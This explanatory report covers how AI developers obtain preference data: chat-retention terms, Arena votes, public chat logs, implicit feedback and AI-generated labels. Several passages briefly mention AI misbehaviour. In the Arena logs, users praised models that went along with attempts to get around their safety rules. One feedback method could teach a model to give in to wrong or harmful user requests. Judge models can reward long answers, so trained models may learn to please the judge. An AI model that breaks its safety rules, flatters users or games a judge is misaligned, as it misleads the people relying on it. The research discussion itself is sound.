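Preference judgements go out of date in much less than five years. Meta's reward model for AI characters became much less accurate within a month, so a five-year-old thumbs-up would be of very little use in judging a current model's answers. Prompts probably stay useful longer, and a developer may need more than 30 days to filter a chat and include it in a training run. These are reasons to keep some chats for months, but they don't explain why Anthropic needs five years. The company says the longer period helps with model development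 and safety.

The woman can switch training off later. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that this keeps her new and stored chats out of future training runs, but her data stays in runs that have already started and in models that Anthropic has already trained.

The effect of her chat stays in the trained model because the model has no separate record of the chat to delete. Training on it changed a huge number of weights slightly, and later examples changed the same weights again. The only sure way to undo its effect is to retrain the model without it, which no developer would do for each person who opts out. If the chat also helped train a reward model, the developer could discard the reward model, but the language model would keep whatever it had learned from those rewards.

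Regulators can make companies delete improperly used personal data and the algorithms built with it. King and colleagues cite three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission did so. None involved a large developer of language models. Complying with the same order would be very expensive for such a developer.

### How a rating can release a whole conversation

A thumbs-down is useless for training without the answer it refers to, and the answer often makes sense only with the messages before it. When someone clicks a thumb, Anthropic therefore stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. This applies even if the user has opted out of training. (Ratings used to last longer. A mid-2024 copy of Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?* gives ten years.)

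The same thing can happen in a business account. In the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic promises not to train on business customers' data by default, but makes an exception for feedback. Suppose an employee pastes a client's draft contract into Claude for Work, gets a poor summary and clicks the thumbs-down. Anthropic may train on that conversation, including the contract, even though the employer chose a service that normally excludes training.

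Anthropic removes the user and customer IDs from the feedback and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. It also leaves out files that Claude fetched from a connected service such as Google Drive, unless someone copied their contents into the chat. An administrator can switch off the rating buttons for the whole organisation, which a law firm or hospital would have good reason to do.

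Rated conversations are thus one of the few ways business data can reach Anthropic's training. They are a poor sample of that data, because users who rate responses are usually unrepresentative and the most cautious organisations may have removed the rating buttons.

### What the Stanford study found

King and colleagues at Stanford University compared Anthropic's terms with those of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents, including privacy policies, the pages these linked to, and the notices each chatbot shows new users. Most dated from May 2025. The team sorted the relevant passages by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second researcher checked each person's work.

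The researchers concluded that all six companies, including Anthropic after its change of terms, appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is good for all but Amazon. Amazon's privacy policy doesn't mention training on chats, and the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot saying that Amazon may keep users' content to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's practice as "Not Specified".

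The table below gives the terms they found for OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2025, next to Anthropic's terms in 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumer chats by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lets users opt out | Yes | Unclear | No clear way | Yes |
| How long it keeps chats | Some indefinitely | 18 months by default; 3 years after human review | No fixed limit | Up to 5 years if training is on |

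It is unclear whether Google let users opt out, because King and colleagues list an opt-out in their table but write elsewhere that Google offers no clear way to do so. OpenAI and Google also had temporary chats, which they didn't use for training. OpenAI kept these for 30 days and Google for three. Meta's terms also let it use posts, photos and captions that people shared on its other products, but not private messages.

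The researchers also found that four of the six companies appear to train on data from children. Google did so for teenagers who opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI this is an inference, because they accepted users from the age of 13 and didn't mention treating those users' chats separately.

A study of policies can show only what companies have reserved the right to do. A developer allowed to train on every chat might use only a small fraction of them, and outsiders have no way to check. Policies also change quickly, and several changed during King and colleagues' study. Their most reliable finding is probably the contrast between consumers and businesses. OpenAI, for instance, left organisations' data out of training unless they opted in, while consumers had to change their settings to get the same protection.

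### European law in late 2026

Companies that train on Europeans' chats often rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis under the GDPR, but lawyers disagree about when it applies. King and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, an American company that collected images of people's faces without consent. European authorities decided that its business interest didn't outweigh those people's rights. A chatbot company has a better argument because its users chose to use its service and can object, but their chats may include details of their health, religion or sex life, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

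The EU may soon settle much of this argument in the companies' favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes on which the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new Article 88 bis would explicitly allow companies to use personal data without consent to develop and run AI systems, on the basis of legitimate interest.

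This is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and must then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. (The part of the Omnibus that postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act took effect in July 2026, but that is a separate law.)

The privacy group noyb strongly opposes the article. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports its argument that the article would permit uses of data for a particular technology, whereas the GDPR normally permits them for a particular purpose, such as preventing fraud. The article would also cover people who have never used an AI company's products, and chats or posts they wrote many years ago. The Council added references to the right to object and the duty to provide safeguards, but critics say both already apply. Max Schrems, the Austrian activist and lawyer, called the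 change a "digital expropriation". If the change passes, opponents could ask the EU's Court of Justice to strike it down, as the court has done with other laws on personal data.

Reports also disagree about whether the Council's text narrows the definition of personal data. The Paypers writes that member states want to narrow it so that user IDs and similar codes often fall outside the GDPR. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council kept the existing definition. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) suggests how both accounts could arise. The definition would stay, but a new Article 25a would clarify when data without names still counts as personal. In line with a recent Court of Justice ruling, the same records could be personal data for the company that collected them but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to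 identify anyone.

This would probably change less for preference data than it seems to. A developer that replaces names with codes but can still link the codes to accounts would still hold personal data. A vendor whose raters judge the chats on the developer's instructions would too, because the new article would treat a company that processes data for another like the company it works for. A buyer that received the chats for its own use, without the key to the codes, might not hold personal data.

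### The work that developers can't use

Excluding business accounts changes the kind of data a developer has as well as the amount. Suppose that 40 of every 100 conversations with a chatbot are professional work, and that 32 of those 40 take place in business accounts. The developer can use the other 68 conversations, of which only 8 are professional. Professional work then makes up about 12% of the training data, compared with 40% of all conversations.

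These numbers are made up, and no published study appears to measure the real effect. The effect could be larger if people who use personal accounts for work are also more likely to opt out. If half of the 8 professional conversations and a fifth of the other 60 drop out, professional work makes up less than 8% of what remains.

The developer could give those few conversations more weight, but they may not resemble the ones it lost. A personal account might contain a tenant's question about a lease or a student's essay on contract law. A business account at a law firm contains the firm's actual contracts, a lawyer's objections to Claude's draft, and the wording she finally used. Developers pay vendors perhaps $150 an hour for corrections similar to these. Because the developer can't use the ones in the business account, it has to hire another lawyer to invent a contract and correct a model's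 work on it.

This problem affects coding less, because many programmers work alone or pay for their own tools, and Anthropic's new terms cover Claude Code on personal plans. But large companies' private code is still mostly unavailable for training, as it is for Cursor, whose team accounts have Privacy Mode on by default.

A developer could ask its business customers for permission to train on their data, perhaps in exchange for a discount. Some might agree for routine work such as answering customers' emails. A bank or hospital would have to consider its clients' confidentiality and the risk that a model might reproduce information from their files. The organisations with the most useful expert data are therefore likely to be the hardest to persuade.

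## Arena and public chat logs for developers without a product

A developer without a popular product has no users to ask for permission to train on their chats. It can look for similar data on Arena, a website where millions of people compare chatbots without pay, and in logs of ordinary conversations that researchers have published.

### How Arena gets people to vote

Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then names the models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the public ranking, which should stop people from favouring a famous name. Arena computes the ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a single score.

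In return, visitors get free access to commercial models, and to unreleased ones under codenames. When it launched its first paid service in September 2025, LMArena claimed more than 3 million users and 2 million votes a month. At that rate, it collects as many comparisons in three weeks as Meta bought for Llama 2 in 14 weeks. Buying two million comparisons at $1 to $10 each would cost $2–20 million. But Arena's votes are spread over many competing models, so each developer's model appears in only a fraction of them.

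### What Arena sells and shares

Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so this income may not recur. The company raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). Arena's press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with.

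These customers buy detailed analyses of how voters judge a model, and samples of the underlying feedback, which Arena offers so that they can check its analysis. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale. It also seems to have a direct competitor in Design Arena, a similar site, although The Next Web writes that it has none left. Sacra estimates that Design Arena reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026 by selling developers private evaluations and preference data.

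Arena therefore ranks the models of companies that pay it. It has promised to judge all public models by the same method, whoever its customers are.

Developers can also get data from Arena without buying an analysis. A developer that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt Arena sends to the model. Arena also shares conversation data with developers when it tests their unreleased models, with the stated aim of helping them improve. The public, including researchers, gets a portion of the data, including prompts, votes and model names, but not full conversation logs. If a release leaves out the two answers that voters compared, nobody can train a reward model on the votes.

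Arena's privacy policy allows it to share users' prompts, votes and "other personal information" with AI developers for developing their products, though its FAQ says that Arena de-identifies whatever it shares. The policy also states that Arena doesn't "sell" personal information as US state privacy laws define the word.

### Unequal access to votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how Arena divided its data among developers. The researchers combined records of 2 million battles, Arena's term for comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The paper discloses that most of them work at Cohere, and that Cohere has models on Arena and had asked why one of its models appeared so rarely.

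"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. One reason was that Arena showed some models far more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena had also practically stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models named only 47. This affected a larger share of the open models than of the proprietary ones.

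Private testing widened the gap in access to Arena data. In the three months before Llama 4's release, Meta tested 27 unreleased variants on Arena and Google tested 10 models. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories. When Cohere ran three private variants instead of one, its share of Arena prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

A developer that tests many variants can also publish the score of the best one, which probably owes part of its score to luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points. Arena correctly replied that such a difference is ordinary statistical noise, but choosing the highest of several scores takes advantage of that noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical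 models would score about 20 points too high on average.

Arena calculates a smaller advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this advantage shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of the time. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect because the result depends on how much they assumed the variants differ. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

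For training, the data from private tests probably matters more than the inflated score. A developer that tests 27 variants on Arena learns which ones people prefer and collects the prompts users send to them. A company with a large product could run the same experiment on its own users.

### Arena's reply and its current rules

Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that any developer may submit as many variants as Arena's systems can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It also pointed out that its policy on unreleased models dated from March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, did write that it worked with developers on "preview testing" of their latest models. Arena still promised to say explicitly that developers may test several variants at once.

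The two sides disagree less about open models than Arena's reply suggests. Arena puts the share of open models at 40.9% and accuses Singh and colleagues of claiming 8.8%. But their paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under an earlier LMArena policy, models with higher scores were more likely to appear. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, makes the chances "typically uniform", with extra appearances for new and leading models. Arena now also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. But the policy sets no fixed limit on private variants. Singh and colleagues had suggested a limit of, for example, three at a time, and wanted Arena to publish every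 variant's score.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* argues that limiting access wouldn't make the competition equal, because large developers would keep the data they already have and could buy more elsewhere. It calls for Arena to release all its data. This would help small developers most, but it would also publish every visitor's conversations, including any personal details they forgot to leave out.

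### What training on Arena data achieved

Singh and colleagues also tried to measure how much training on Arena data helps a model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times on the same number of examples, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of them from Arena battles. The 70% share was about 116,000 examples. They had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena Hard, whose prompts come from Arena, and tested each version's general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

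| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues report that the win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that Arena Hard is a fixed set of questions judged by a model, so the result doesn't show that a developer could double its win rate with real voters. That objection to the exact figure is fair, but Singh and colleagues note that Arena Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own, so some benefit with real voters seems likely.

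The experiment is weaker evidence about the value of votes. The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so the gain may have come from practising on the kinds of prompts that Arena's visitors write. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The small drop on MMLU also suggests that the model got better at Arena's questions without becoming more capable in general.

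### Voters, users and paid raters

Like paid raters, Arena's voters deliberately choose between two answers, but nobody screens them, gives them instructions or checks their work. About 5 million people a month take part for free, drawn by the unreleased models, according to Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. They have no financial reason to rush, though they also lack a strong reason to read carefully.

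Like ordinary users, voters judge answers to their own prompts, but many of them come to test models and don't need the answer. Someone who asks how many r's are in "strawberry" already knows, so they can easily spot a mistake. A user who asks whether to accept a job offer has a stake in the advice that someone testing models doesn't have.

Arena's prompts also cover an unusual mix of subjects. Singh and colleagues write that its visitors are often software developers and like puzzles and maths problems. In a published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. At the time of their study, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, roughly 2,000 words, which is too short for many contracts. A company building a model for lawyers would therefore learn little from Arena about working with contracts, one of lawyers' most common tasks.

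### Two public logs

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public datasets of real conversations. The researchers behind WildChat gave people free use of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from Arena's site. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* describes WildChat's conversations as longer and closer to everyday needs than Arena's, which it says contain more odd test cases and poorly defined tasks.

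Both logs contain few explicit judgements, so a developer has to find feedback in what users wrote next. A user might praise the answer, rephrase the question, point out a mistake, correct it, or ask for something that was missing. Researchers read 109 conversations and marked every message that did one of these things. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did nearly all messages from the fifth onwards. Nearly all of this feedback was negative.

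People can't label a million conversations by hand, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. It missed 64% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Any analysis of the full logs that relies on such labels is therefore unreliable.

Praise was also a doubtful signal. In the Arena log, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users thanked the model for going along. Training on the praised answers would reward the model for breaking those rules, so the researchers used only negative feedback.

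Researchers took 1,000 exchanges with dissatisfied users from each log. They had a stronger model read each complaint and rewrite the answer, then fine-tuned a model on the new answers. This helped on MT-Bench, a set of short, human-written test questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

One of their checks compared the rewritten answers with fresh ones that the same stronger model had produced from the prompt alone. A reward model preferred the rewritten answer only 48% of the time when it could see the user's complaint, and 19% of the time when it couldn't. Most of the improvement over the original answers therefore seems to have come from using a stronger model, and the users' complaints added little. This may explain why the gains were so limited.

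### Learning from a complaint one word at a time

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use follow-up messages without classifying them or bringing in a stronger model. In their example, a user wants a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for YES or NO only. The method has three steps:

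1. The model reads the original question and calculates how likely it was to write each token of its answer.
2. It reads the question again, this time with the complaint added as a hint, and recalculates the probability of the same tokens.
3. Training makes the tokens that became more likely in the second reading more common, and the others rarer.

The strength of the signal for each token is:

A = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

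In an invented example, the probability of "YES" rises from 90% to 95% when the complaint is in the model's context, while the probability of continuing with a comma falls from 40% to 5%. The signal is about +0.05 for "YES" and −2.08 for the comma, so training leaves the correct part of the answer almost unchanged and strongly discourages the explanation. A thumbs-down would have counted against both. If the user had changed the subject instead of complaining, the probabilities should barely change, and the model would learn very little.

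Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from a curated part of WildChat. Scores improved on most tests, but usually only slightly. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, one model's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, and the other three gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points. On the hard prompts of Arena Hard's second version, two models gained 1.5 and 0.3 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.2. Complex questions benefited least both here and in the 2025 study, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first seem to.

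The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was off-policy for all four models. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their method, which they designed for a model that learns from replies to its own answers. A company with a product could use the method as designed.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the method trains the model towards whatever the user in the conversation wants. The model could therefore learn to give in to users who are wrong or who ask for something it should refuse.

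### Which users pay attention

When ChatGPT asks users to choose between two answers, many may click on one without reading either. The usual checks don't work because the developer can't insert questions with known answers among users' own prompts or ask people to repeat their choices. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests generating the two answers with models of unequal quality. Careful users should choose the better model's answer more often, while careless ones will choose each about half the time.

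Let μ be the share of comparisons in which careful users would choose the better model, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Then:

P(user chooses the better model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If a fully attentive user chooses the better model 70% of the time, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 does so 60% of the time. Cai and Li's algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from past choices, and the developer trains only on the choices of attentive users. Cai and Li report that this improved training in their experiments.

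The method needs many choices from each person. If a developer kept only users who picked the better model in at least 12 of 20 comparisons, it would keep 89% of fully attentive users, but also 25% of those who click at random. With 100 comparisons and a cutoff of 60, it would keep about 99% and 3%. Few people answer that many. Arena gets 2 million votes a month from 3 million users, an average of less than one each, although some people must vote far more than others.

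The developer must also know μ, how often the better model gives the better response. If users choose the better model 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive and the models close in quality (μ = 60%), or they may be mostly careless and the better model may give the better response every time (μ = 100% and η = 0.2). Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few dozen examples to estimate μ, but this seems too few. With 40 examples, an estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the developer couldn't be sure which model was better.

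In its simplest form, the method also assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the developer would discard their choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to reduce this problem.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Users who never vote or reply still scroll and read. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether this behaviour reveals which answer a user prefers in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk to ask chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. Ten times a second, their website recorded the worker's mouse position and estimated their gaze through their webcam. The dataset covers 1,336 questions from 59 workers, and about half of the questions have two answers shown side by side.

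A reward model given only the text predicted the workers' choices 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. One that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%, or 63% without the gaze data. People tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, especially for long answers, because people had to move the mouse over them to scroll.

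The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the examples they later used for testing. When they used every measurement, accuracy was 61%. The sample of 695 paired comparisons is also small, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks.

They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from the mouse data raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text alone and only 0.11 for the workers' actual choices. Chang and colleagues explain that their training method could use the confidence level attached to each prediction, which the choices lacked. Adding the gaze data made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19.

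Paid workers who must spend at least 90 seconds on a conversation and then compare two answers probably read more attentively than ordinary users. Most chatbots also show only one answer at a time. For the smaller set of questions with a single answer, the researchers predicted with 63% accuracy whether workers preferred that answer to the previous one.

A more basic limitation is that this reward model needs a person's movements for every answer it scores. For reinforcement learning, the developer would therefore still have to train an ordinary reward model on the predicted choices. The developer would also have to collect the movements in its own interface, since the public logs contain only text. Arena could do this more easily, because its privacy policy already covers whether visitors highlight or copy an answer.

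### How far public data can replace a log

Public logs are most useful as a source of prompts. A small developer can take 50,000 real questions from WildChat, have its current model write two answers to each, and pay raters to compare them. At $1 to $10 per comparison, this costs $50,000 to $500,000. The developer doesn't need raters to invent questions, but it still has to pay for their judgements. The prompts also become outdated, because people ask different things once models can do more. Newer prompts clearly helped in Meta's test with AI characters.

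The developer can get judgements of its own model by submitting it to Arena. A model that appeared in 3.3% of 2 million monthly battles would take part in 66,000. But when Singh and colleagues wrote, a developer whose model ran on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from its model's battles, or about 13,000 battles. The opposing answer usually comes from a competitor's model, so training on a battle that the developer's model lost teaches it to write more like the competitor's, which the competitor's terms of use may forbid. Arena also decides how often the model appears and when to retire it.

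Arena is therefore reasonable for testing whether a new version is better than the last one, but less reliable as a source of training data. A developer that depends on Arena also can't see what users do after they vote. Cursor can see whether a programmer keeps the code, and Meta can see whether a user comes back the next day. Neither Arena's votes nor the public logs contain such evidence about a developer's current model, so the developer needs its own users or a partner willing to share data from theirs.

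## Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and AI labels in place of human ones

A developer without users or money for raters can ask a language model which of two answers is better. If this AI feedback is good enough, the developer doesn't need a vendor or user interaction data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, tested this approach with Tülu 3 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in 2025, two families of models whose preference training relied on AI labels instead of hired raters. It released the data and code for both.

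### GPT-4o as a rater

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it on example answers. They then built preference pairs in four steps:

1. They gathered about 271,000 prompts for the version with 8 billion parameters. Some came from real conversations in WildChat, and models wrote others.
2. They collected four answers to each prompt from a pool of models, some of them about nine times as large as the one in training. The pool included Tülu itself, which kept part of the data on-policy.
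3. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions.
4. The answer with the highest average score became the chosen one, and one of the lower-scoring answers became the rejected one.

If the four averages are 4.5, 4.0, 3.75 and 2.5, the first answer is the preferred one in the pair, and any of the other three may be the rejected one. The researchers then trained Tülu on the pairs with direct preference optimization. Its average score on 11 standard tests rose from 57.2 to 63.0.

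### From six cents a label to less than one

Using GPT-4o to score responses for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). That is about 3.7 cents per pair of responses. At $1 to $10 per comparison, human labels would have cost between $271,000 and $2.7 million.

In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human one 67 cents, about 11 times as much. By Lambert's 2026 estimates, a human label now costs at least 100 times as much as an AI one. A dataset as large as Llama 2's would cost less than $14,000 with AI labels and at least $1.4 million with human ones.

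AI feedback also avoids most of the scheduling problems that come with vendors. A developer can start using a judge model the same day and pause it when the model being trained isn't ready. The judge can also score answers directly during reinforcement learning, so the developer doesn't have to train a reward model that goes out of date. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested this on summarization, and people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model built on AI labels.

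### Pairs that nobody judged

Geng and colleagues went further and removed the judge. They had two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, answer Tülu's prompts, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. This rule matched GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time. The larger Qwen model was no better overall than Tülu was before preference training, yet training on these pairs raised Tülu's average score to 63.4, slightly above the result with the original data. When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, the average was 62.9, so paying for a judge brought no measurable benefit on these tests.

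Tülu could learn from answers no better than its own because preference training teaches the difference between two answers. If the larger model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, the pairs point towards fewer mistakes, even if both models make plenty. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier, where the useful signal is:

(αc − αr)(1 − α0²)

Here α measures how closely a classifier matches a perfect one, which has a value of 1. The source of the chosen labels has value αc, the source of the rejected labels αr, and the classifier in training α0. The two sources affect the signal only through the gap between αc and αr, and the signal shrinks as the trained classifier improves. With a gap of 0.2, the signal is 0.10 when α0 is 0.7 and 0.02 when α0 is 0.95. If language models behave similarly, the developer of a leading model would gain less from this trick than Ai2 did.

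Results from 2026 are mixed. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained a model on pairs of answers to maths problems and varied which answers were correct. The best and worst arrangements ended only 1.1 points apart, and the model improved even when both answers were wrong, so much of what it learned seems to have come from the quality of the reasoning. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found much smaller gains than Geng and colleagues. Averaged over different pairs of generating models, benchmark scores changed by −0.14% to +0.82%, depending on the setup.

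### What Olmo 3 changed

Ai2 used larger gaps between the models writing the chosen and rejected answers for Olmo 3. For the version that writes out its reasoning, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 prompts with a chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. Training Olmo to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it on the pairs instead raised the score to 72.9.

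Ai2 also updated Tülu's method for the version that answers directly, using GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models to write the answers. The table shows how an early 7-billion-parameter model performed when trained on different preference data. The average covers nine tests, including AlpacaEval.

| Preference data | Average score | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 35.2 |
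| Newer judge and newer answers | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 |

The better judge didn't help at first. Ai2 says this was because the newer models all wrote good answers, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. In the earlier example with averages of 4.5, 4.0, 3.75 and 2.5, always rejecting the worst answer gives a gap of 2 points, while choosing the rejected answer at random gives an average gap of 1.1.

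The update raised Olmo's AlpacaEval score by 12 points, but its average on the other tests fell from 58.1 to 56.4. Olmo may have become better at chatting, or it may have learned to give answers that judge models rate highly. AlpacaEval can't be used to tell which happened, because its judge is a model. The gain from combining both kinds of pairs is also less general than it looks, because about 70% of it comes from a single reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard.

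### Whether people like the results

Most of Ai2's tests have fixed answers, so they can't show whether people would prefer a model trained on human labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers trained one model on human preferences and another on labels from PaLM 2, then had people compare each with a baseline that had no preference training. On summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to that baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73%. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and when people compared the two trained models directly, they chose each about equally often. On prompts that tested for harmful answers, the model trained on AI labels gave a harmless answer 88% of the time, against 76% for the one trained on human labels.

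This is good evidence that AI labels can replace those of ordinary raters on ordinary tasks. It provides little evidence about tax advice or medicine, where general raters are a weak standard to match. The models being trained were also small, and the human labels came from public datasets that other laboratories had collected for their own models.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias". People's mistakes are mostly random, whereas a judge model tends to repeat the same mistake.

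Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users prefer the shorter of two explanations, but a judge model picks the shorter one only 40% of the time. If b is the judge's bias, p the share of its labels that favour the shorter answer and n the number of labels, the typical error in the developer's estimate is:

√(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

More labels reduce only the sampling error, the term that contains n. After 100 labels, the developer would estimate 40%, give or take 5 points. After 10,000, the margin would be half a point, but the estimate would still be 30 points too low. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the shorter answer would score about 0.4 below the longer one when it should score 0.85 above it, so training would wrongly push the chatbot toward longer answers. A hundred labels from randomly chosen users would have been enough to get the direction right.

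AI labels can still be the better choice when their bias is small. A judge with a bias of 5 points is about as accurate on one such question as 100 human labels. But a reward model has to learn the answers to thousands of them. Matching the judge on 5,000 questions would take 500,000 human labels, which cost between $500,000 and $5 million.

Preference training can also exaggerate a bias. In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, a model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer was trained to prefer answers with three headings over those with two. It ended up writing 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. A slight preference for long answers could grow in the same way.

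Both kinds of preference pairs in *Olmo 3* were biased towards long answers, because judge models tend to favour them and large models write longer answers than small ones. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens (about 400 words) longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts, Ai2 therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on some tests, mainly in maths, but Ai2's staff almost always preferred the more concise model when they tried it, and it did better after reinforcement learning. Ai2 still needed human judgment, though not from thousands of people, to decide that shorter answers were worth the lower scores.

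Human raters can share a bias too. The raters for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 seem to have favoured long answers. Lambert's "low-bias" therefore describes humans relative to models, and it doesn't hold for every group of raters.

Disagreement with people doesn't prove that an AI judge is biased, because people also disagree with each other. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human raters about 65% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, though on different prompts. To find a bias, a developer has to examine the comparisons where the judge and people disagree, for instance by checking whether the judge usually chose the longer answer.

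### Sending some comparisons to people

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that adding AI labels to human ones was no better than using the human labels alone. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, had more success combining the two by choosing which comparisons people should judge. They collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 comparisons and used them to train a model that predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and AI labels. They then used these predictions to send each comparison to a person or a judge model.

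The best mixtures beat purely human and purely AI labels by 7–13% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This fits the argument about bias, since a person adds little when a judge model is already reliable. But the method needs comparisons with both human and AI labels before it can identify where human labels are worth paying for.

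When a developer mixes human and AI labels, the human labels account for nearly all of the cost. If it sends 20,000 of 100,000 comparisons to people at $5 each and the rest to a model at 1 cent each, it pays $100,000 for the human labels and $800 for the AI labels. Human labels for all 100,000 would cost $500,000, so the mix cuts the vendor bill by 80%, though the developer still needs a vendor for the remaining 20,000.

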